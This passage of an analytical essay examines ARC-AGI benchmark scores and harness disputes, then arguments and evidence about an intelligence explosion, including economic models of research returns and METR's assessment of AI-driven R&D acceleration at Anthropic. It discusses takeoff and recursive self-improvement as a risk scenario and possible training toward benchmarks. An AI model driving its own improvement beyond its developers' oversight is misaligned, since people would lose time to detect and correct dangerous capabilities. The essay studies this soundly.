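| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
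| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the competition entries had tight compute limits and were tested on different hidden puzzles from the commercial models.

His prediction held for about five years. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second test, notes that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score on the first test rose only to about 34%. Then competitors began using test-time training, in which a program adjusts the network's parameters using each new puzzle's examples before answering. This raised the top prize-winning score to 53.5%. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% by reasoning at length, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute.

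ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30, and at least two people solved each one. When the test launched, ARC Prize (2025) said it exposed gaps that "scaling up" alone does not close. Language models without a reasoning stage scored zero. The Decoder reported that the score of Team ARChitects, the 2024 winners, fell from 53.5% to 3%.

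The cost per puzzle varied widely. The 2025 competition winner scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81, and a harness by the company Poetiq raised Gemini's score to 54% at $31. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the 90.4% score from July 2026, 16 months after the test came out.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third test, describes 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The paper divides the work into exploring, modelling how the game behaves, choosing a goal, and planning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

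A model's score depends on how many moves it makes. For each level, the designers divide a human player's number of moves by the model's and square the result. If the person took 10 moves and the model took 20, the model gets 25%, and if it took 100 it gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves that affect the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. The score therefore measures how efficiently a model uses experience, regardless of how much compute it uses.

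Humans solve 100% of the games in the sense that at least some people can solve each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them completed every level, so a typical person would not solve all the games. The standard for the number of moves is roughly the median among only the people who finished the level.

ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Astra's run on the 55 games used to test commercial models cost $26,098, or about $475 per game. Chollet measures how efficiently a system uses experience, so Astra may do well by his measure even though it is very expensive to run.

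### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize at first gave every model the same short prompt, with no tools, and carried only the model's visible reply forward to the next turn. It had good reason to be strict, because a harness built by researchers at Duke University had raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. People who knew some of the games had supplied strategies for them, so the high score partly reflected their knowledge of the games.

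OpenAI objected that the rules also excluded two ordinary settings. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes retaining a model's private reasoning between turns and using "compaction", which summarises old material when a conversation becomes too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% with these settings, against 7.8% officially. That is nearly five times the official score, while OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so the percentages may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were, provided the tester reported them and their cost.

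ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways, as it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
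| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions as every other company's model, and 99.9% with the memory that OpenAI designed for it. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817, presumably because the model did not have to keep working out the same things. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because without a hidden stage it reasons in its visible notes, which the harness preserves.

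The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

The 99.9% score seems more relevant to what AI can now do. A human tester remembers what she was thinking a move ago, so erasing a model's reasoning gives it a handicap that no person in the study had. The two settings also contain no knowledge of the games, so they do not supply skill in the way that the Duke harness did. The Standard score is better for ranking models, though it will favour those that write good notes. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should solve the games on the Standard harness, but it now publishes both scores.

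### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

OpenAI declared that AGI had arrived, citing the 99.9% score, while Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize gives two main reasons. It said when it launched the test that full marks would not prove AGI, and the games, unlike most situations people face, are small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, where the same move in the same position always has the same result.

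The foundation's earlier statements are consistent with this, though easy to misread. When it previewed the games in 2025, The Decoder quoted the team as writing, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI". That statement does not imply that we will have AGI once the gap closes.

Still, the foundation was wrong to expect any machine that solved the games to need many more moves than people. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

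### Barriers that fall within months

Proponents can point to how quickly machines' scores have risen on each test. Machines took about five years to reach 75% on ARC-AGI-1, 16 months to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and a little over five months to reach 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. In July, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend continued, the third test would be saturated by the end of the year. With the Provider Adapter, saturation took about two months.

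The starting scores are less informative than they look. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models cannot, so a new test will begin near zero however capable the models are. This weakens the sceptic's inference from 0.5% in March to a deep deficiency. It also makes part of the later rise unremarkable, because a score near zero can hardly fall, but it explains the speed of the rise less easily.

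Chollet and his colleagues reply that the newer systems are a different kind of system. Scaling up pretraining failed on ARC-AGI-1, and scores rose sharply only when systems began to search and reason about each new puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* adds that even the latest language models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without this reasoning stage. So Chollet was right about the methods of 2019. But he had expected a solution to look more like a program that writes programs, and reasoning models are still large networks trained on data, with additional training and inference compute. He did allow in 2019 that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly, which is roughly what happened.

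Small systems give his side some further support. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with only seven million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another, with 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 by training on each puzzle separately. A system apparently doesn't need to be large to get a moderate score. But these networks can do hardly anything else, so they are also evidence that a system can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without general intelligence. Chollet had admitted in 2019 that nobody had established whether success on his puzzles predicts success on other tasks.

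### Did the laboratories train for the test?

A more damaging explanation is that the developers gave the model this skill through extensive practice. A model can invent new puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The hidden puzzles would then resemble puzzles it had practised, even if nobody had leaked them.

Chollet and colleagues found that the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This is good evidence that the model had been exposed to ARC data. The researchers say they cannot measure how much of the score came from practice on such data, or tell whether the developers gave the model that practice on purpose.

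The designers tried to prevent the same thing with ARC-AGI-3 by making the hidden games differ substantially from the public ones. But once the format was public, developers could still train on games of the same general type. The best evidence that such training matters comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on another game that combined rules in an unusual way.

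Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzle games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize instead attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning, noting that the model had translated games into algebra. Both explanations could be true, since practice on many games might teach a model to write down rules and test them.

A broader measure also gives some reason for caution about Astra. The Next Web reports that Astra at first scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of general ability by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, despite the eightfold difference on ARC-AGI-3. The firm rebuilt its index with harder tasks the next day, so the old version may have measured differences between top models poorly. Even so, the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not show that general intelligence has risen eightfold.

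Training toward the format can't easily explain all of Astra's performance. Astra had to work out the rules and goals of dozens of games it had not seen, and it did so in fewer moves than most people who finished them. If practice on other games made this possible, then that practice generalised quite widely, and such generalisation is at least part of what Chollet set out to measure.

### Chollet's changing view

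In 2019, Chollet compared deep-learning systems to a program that looks up similar situations. After o3, he accepted that machines had some fluid intelligence. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said he had shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five.

Chollet remained sceptical about the methods. In January 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that AI reasoning still depended on how much a model knew about a subject, whereas human reasoning did not. They said machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce revolutionary new ideas were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". In the spring, according to Semafor, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. The improvement came within months, and ARC Prize, consistent with his earlier statement, called it meaningful progress towards generalisation.

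Astra's performance does not refute the claim about revolutionary ideas, because working out a 20-minute game is a much smaller achievement than inventing a new science. But it does make the confident tone taken in January look unwise.

### When a new test moves the goalposts

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, complained that whenever someone got a computer to do something like play good draughts, critics said it was not thinking. Chollet replied in 2019 that we can infer general intelligence from a person's skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing the game and the person must have learned it with abilities that work elsewhere. A chess program can reach the same skill by a shortcut, so he argued that no particular skill demonstrates intelligence unless that skill is learning new skills across a broad range.

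This is a good answer about chess, but it is less convincing about ARC, which he designed to test exactly that kind of learning. He also wrote in 2019 that a human-level solver would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called the claim highly speculative and said it might fail if the puzzles had unforeseen shortcuts. Because he gave that warning in advance, it is fair for him to look for shortcuts now. But he should also give some weight to the possibility that the machines passed because they have much of the ability ARC was designed to test.

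A new test is a fair refinement if it corrects a fault that its designer could have identified without knowing who would pass. The move to games meets this standard because Chollet had already listed the fixed question-and-answer format as a weakness in 2019, and suggested letting the solver ask for more examples and counting how much feedback it needed. The move therefore didn't introduce a new criterion, although *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, calls it "a fundamental reconceptualization of intelligence evaluation".

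The foundation has made its scoring slightly more lenient. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch the foundation compared models with the second-best of ten people. By April it was comparing them with a player nearer the middle of those who finished.

ARC-AGI-2 is a less clear case. It tested deeper combinations of rules, but it was mainly a harder version of the same test, and its low scores were little evidence of whether machines lacked a necessary mechanism. In December 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He would have shifted the criterion if he had said that passing ARC-AGI-1 meant AGI and then withdrawn this after o3.

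That criterion has stayed the same, and one new test that satisfies both halves of it is enough to show that something is missing. Its weakness is that nobody can be sure it has been met, since someone might later find another such task. One peculiar failure also counts against AGI, however many things the system does better than people. Someone worried about catastrophe would want to know what the remaining failures prevent a system from doing.

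The next version of ARC-AGI may be harder to defend. ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Very few people could redesign an AI system or make an original discovery in a 90-minute session, so such a test would break the rule that tasks must be easy for ordinary people. A machine could then fail the test even if it had every ability that most people have.

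## Can AI speed up its own improvement? The intelligence explosion argument

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest research ideas, so part of the work on each new model comes from earlier ones. I. J. Good thought that such a loop would lead to an intelligence explosion. AI could also pass the human level slowly, but an explosion would leave much less time to notice a dangerous capability and prepare for it.

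### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's passage into a formal argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
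2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each line is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of motive or deliberate prevention gets in the way. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion could come true much more slowly than "explosion" suggests.

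Chalmers supports the first premise partly by noting that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that people could do it faster. For the second, he argues that developers will probably reach AI by a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm they can improve or run for longer. Human reproduction also creates intelligent beings, but people can't extend it in this way to produce greater intelligence.

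The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on Good's chain of machines, in which each machine designs the next. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the series.

This step depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series designs a better one, yet none is more than about 21% above the starting point. So Good was wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

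Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects on what people design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing of importance. This example shows that a modest advantage can matter enormously at one moment, but it is weaker evidence about a long series of improvements, because it took many thousands of people to improve on Turing's designs and they faced harder problems. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none of them concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

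Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence", which answers much of Pinker's complaint. A system needs only one ability, such as programming, that lets it build successors with more of that ability. For the result to matter, other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, have to increase too. Chalmers admits that how closely these abilities are connected is an open question.

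A separate argument is that AI could speed up its own improvement. In a 1996 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to humanity, supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are machines that run on the computers they design, the next doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. This treats chip design as pure thought and ignores the time needed to build factories. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 and later marked the essay obsolete.

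### Hanson and Chollet against a sudden takeoff

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single project's AI might learn to rewrite itself and go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful in weeks or less. He pointed to evolution, which had turned an ape's brain into a human one in a few million years, allowing humans to build cities even though the two brains have much the same parts.

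Hanson replied that people built cities with knowledge, tools and trading partners that had accumulated over thousands of years. He expected AI to improve in the same way, through many small innovations that firms make and sell to one another, so that no single project would outgrow the rest of the world. He still expected fast growth. Farming and then industry had each made the economy grow many times faster, and he thought machine minds could reduce its doubling time to between a week and a month.

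So far Hanson has been right that no single project would leave the rest behind. Several companies have models of similar ability, and they all need datacentres that cost billions of dollars. *Foom & Doom 1* still defends the sudden version of the argument. It predicts that someone will discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that is far more powerful than present AI and needs much less compute, and it cites the human brain as proof that this is possible. Nobody can rule this out, but the progress of language models is hardly evidence for it.

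Chollet argued against the idea on different grounds in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially. He added that most of a person's intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books and institutions, so improving only the brain would soon stop helping.

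Proponents can answer that science could never improve scientists' brains or copy a good scientist overnight. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports on a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others, who estimate that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand now working on the most advanced models. These machines would also have access to civilisation's books and software. Chollet's argument still gives good reason to expect diminishing returns, but the feedback loop in science was much weaker than the one proponents fear.

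### Thorstad and the rising cost of ideas

Thorstad focuses on the step that Chalmers's commentators had neglected. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he defines the hypothesis as the claim that recursive self-improvement will make the general intelligence of artificial agents grow at an accelerating rate, and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. He thinks the claim about acceleration needs much better evidence than its supporters have given.

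Thorstad objects that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that a process with several essential parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, so progress in algorithms could stall for lack of data or hardware. Hardware also faces physical limits, because transistors can't shrink below the size of a few atoms and computers need energy. And large increases in computing power have often produced only small gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

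Physical limits mean that an intelligence explosion would have to end, but those limits are probably far above human level because, as Good noted, a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the argument, and much of the economic work on the subject is about them.

The chip figures weaken the proponents' case less than they seem to. Over those four decades or so, density doubled about 20 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced nearly five doublings of density. Ideas had become much harder to find, but extra research was still very productive. An intelligence explosion depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly the ability to find them grows.

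### The returns to research

Economists put this comparison into an equation that Charles Jones developed in 1995 to explain growth. Applied to AI software, it is

d*S*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *S*^(1−β)

- *S* is the level of software. When *S* doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same result.
- d*S*/d*t* is the speed at which *S* improves.
- *R* is research effort.
- λ is the effect of extra effort. If λ is 1, twice as much effort produces improvements twice as fast. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
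- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling *S* halves the percentage improvement that the same effort yields.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. Replacing *R* with *S* and dividing by *S* gives a growth rate proportional to *S*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Researchers usually write this threshold as *r* = 1, where *r* = λ/β.

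This example assumes β = 1, so *r* equals λ. At *r* = 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^0.2. It rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, with every doubling of *S*, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. At *r* = 0.7, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(−0.3), and each doubling takes about 23% more time than the last. The results below assume that the first doubling takes a year.

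| *r* (with β = 1) | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 6.5 years | 30 years |

At *r* = 1.2, the formula predicts that software will become infinitely good after 7.7 years. This can't happen, so *r* would have to fall at some point. The formula is better for describing how an explosion might begin than for predicting where it would stop.

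The pace also depends on the individual values of λ and β, not only on *r*. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is again 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last. An *r* just above 1 could therefore mean gradual acceleration over many years.

When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, the same comparison as for chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year and assume that research effort also tripled, which gives an *r* of ln 3/ln 3, or 1. They also list an estimate of tenfold yearly progress, which would raise *r* to 2.1, and an estimate of 1.5-fold yearly progress for small models, which would lower it to about 0.4.

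Other researchers have found similarly wide ranges. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used a central estimate of about 1.2 in 2025, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found values above 1 for some kinds of software and below 1 for others. Their value for computer chess, where the records are unusually good, was a little below 1. This evidence is too weak to support much confidence that the true value is above or below 1.

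### Do experiments need too many chips?

The calculation with a fixed number of chips assumed that twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research. But these researchers would also need chips to test their ideas, and those chips are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments.

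Suppose a project takes three weeks of thinking and programming and three weeks of experiments. An AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would still need three weeks for the experiments, so research would go only twice as fast, however many AI researchers were added.

Proponents reasonably reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Better researchers might also choose more informative experiments, stop hopeless ones early, or learn enough from small models to avoid testing large ones. If choosing experiments well can replace a large amount of compute, then compute is much less of a bottleneck.

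Learning from small models may not work well, however. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that much past progress in algorithms helped mainly at large scale. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and software quality *A*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 then adds nothing, so an automated laboratory that invented better algorithms could not benefit from them until someone built more chips.

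Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of compute and labour to try to measure how easily laboratories can replace compute with labour, but their results were inconclusive. A company can also get around the compute limit by selling better AI and using the money to buy more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that total AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. This cycle could also accelerate progress, but its pace would depend on how quickly factories and power stations can be built.

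### Three claims about automation

People who discuss recursive self-improvement often run together three claims.

1. *AI does much of the work.* Models carry out a large share of the tasks in AI research.
2. *AI raises the rate of progress.* New models improve faster than they would if people worked alone.
3. *The rate keeps rising by itself.* Each improvement brings the next one sooner, even without more chips or staff.

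In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham complained that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for faster than exponential growth. They avoid the term and ask instead whether an acceleration is "self-sustaining", meaning that the rate keeps rising by itself.

AI can do much of the work of AI development without greatly speeding up progress if the remaining work takes most of the time. It can also speed up progress once without causing any further speedup. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains the difference between limited and self-sustaining gains with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. If each unit of improvement leads to 0.8 units in the next development cycle, then 0.64 in the one after, and so on, the total approaches five units, including the original.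 That is a large benefit, but the process dies out. If each unit led to 1.1 units, the effects would keep growing. A laboratory with a number below 1 can still progress quickly if it has good researchers and plenty of chips, and one with a number above 1 may show no visible acceleration at first.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March according to InfoCom. InfoCom describes this as work that AI completed with people supervising only its general direction. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact percentage is somewhat doubtful, but the rating method alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

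If the 26% had taken 26% of researchers' time and AI now did it instantly, research would take 74% as long as before, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, since AI also assists with the other 74%, or smaller if experiments are the bottleneck. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that governments should revise any plans that assume slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. That threshold is a sensible warning sign, but reaching it would not establish that the loop sustains itself.

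OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the work. OpenAI's researchers have begun to use such systems heavily. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending measures how much researchers use the agents, but it is a poor measure of how much the agents contribute to the research.

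*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's history of its own methods, describes a change from chatbots that produced short snippets of code to agents that write whole files. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a better program may be shorter. A more interesting measure is how often models make better research decisions than human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

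METR ran a more open-ended test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Over 82 steps, volunteers had made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4% a step. METR estimated that people spent roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,500, on each 1% of improvement, much of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models made only small contributions.

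Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches may pick a lot of fruit on its first day and very little afterwards. The speedrun was a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements before it started, but it was also a relevant one because frontier laboratories have already found the easy improvements to their own algorithms.

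### How much faster progress has become

The best evidence on the rate of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they also interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks.

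METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, which is that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3. Some acceleration therefore looks likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

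METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. If these figures are right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without the extra help from AI.

Software progress may have sped up by more than a factor of 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that better algorithms usually supply about two-fifths of the growth in effective compute, and more chips supply the rest. If Anthropic's earlier progress had this mix and the contribution from chips didn't change, the contribution from software must have roughly tripled for the total to reach 1.9 times its earlier rate. This calculation is rough, but it shows why even a doubling of the overall pace could be a big change.

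Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the employees put little effort into their answers, and that a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. For example, an engineer who writes code faster may still have to wait for chips.

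There are also reasons to doubt METR's own estimate. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, which may be the tasks on which AI has improved most, and the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than they would with an ordinary scientific paper.

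Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised by the result and thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. He notes that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". METR's official position was milder. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

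AI progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. If people invent a better method, progress can speed up for a while and then slow down again. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's case that AI caused most of the recent acceleration therefore matters as much as the acceleration itself, and much of that case is in the part Anthropic removed.

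### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate this two months before METR's assessment. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiplied three quantities:

- *r*, which they set at 1;
- the proportional rise in research effort that comes from one more index point;
- the index points that come from more efficient software, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain.

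The loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1. With *r* = 1, that requires each index point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff had reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. They concluded that the loops were "not currently strong enough" but seemed to be strengthening.

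The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas a rise from 9% to 15% is less than a doubling. Much of the difference could come from assumptions about how much AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and cite a survey of technical workers who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains would mean only 2–4% a point, so the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself, which is much closer to Naam's estimate.

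Uncertainty about *r* could move the answer in the other direction. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and *r* is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and a real gain of 9% would be enough. If *r* is 0.4, the threshold is about 40%, far above anyone's estimate. The conclusion that the loop is too weak is therefore a reasonable best guess, but too uncertain to rely on heavily.

The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in October doesn't settle the matter either. It came from polls that METR hardly trusted. Over 16 points it would be almost exactly 15% a point, but the employees were describing a more capable model than Opus 4.8, so the gain covers more points and the rate per point is lower.

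Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's other reasons. Naam argued in September that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that progress needs exponentially more compute and money, and that there was no sign yet of an acceleration. METR's assessment has since weakened the last point. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could still think the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, so Naam's reading was fair for an outsider in September. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also think AI ideas are getting harder to find, because each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

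Patel expects models to improve at AI research much as they did at mathematics, where they went from hopeless to outstanding in about three years. He thinks persistence gets results in both fields and that both have many easy advances left to make. The comparison works well for tasks such as making a program run faster, where a computer can check the result immediately. It works less well for deciding which new design is worth a billion-dollar training run, because researchers can't find out whether they chose well until they have spent the money.

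METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Even a year of rapid progress would not show that progress keeps accelerating by itself. To test that properly, a company would have to hold its chips and staff constant and see whether progress still accelerated. No company is likely to do this while its rivals keep growing, so Cunningham and colleagues instead ask laboratories to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

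A feedback loop could also be strong enough to accelerate progress in a narrow field and then run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of training until another part limits further progress. For example, if a program already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, that efficiency can at most double. AI might also become much better at AI research without improving as much at other tasks. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts the usual inference that general superintelligence will arrive soon after AI research is automated, because the industry has increasingly focused its models on coding and AI research.

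Chalmers raised the same problem when he asked which other abilities would rise with the one that improves itself. The general factor in test scores is some reason to expect that many would, but it doesn't guarantee that they would keep pace during a very rapid acceleration. Narayanan, who thinks of AI as a normal technology, still takes the possibility of such an acceleration seriously. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends his view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as his example.

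## Does more intelligence mean more power? AI 2027 against AI as Normal Technology

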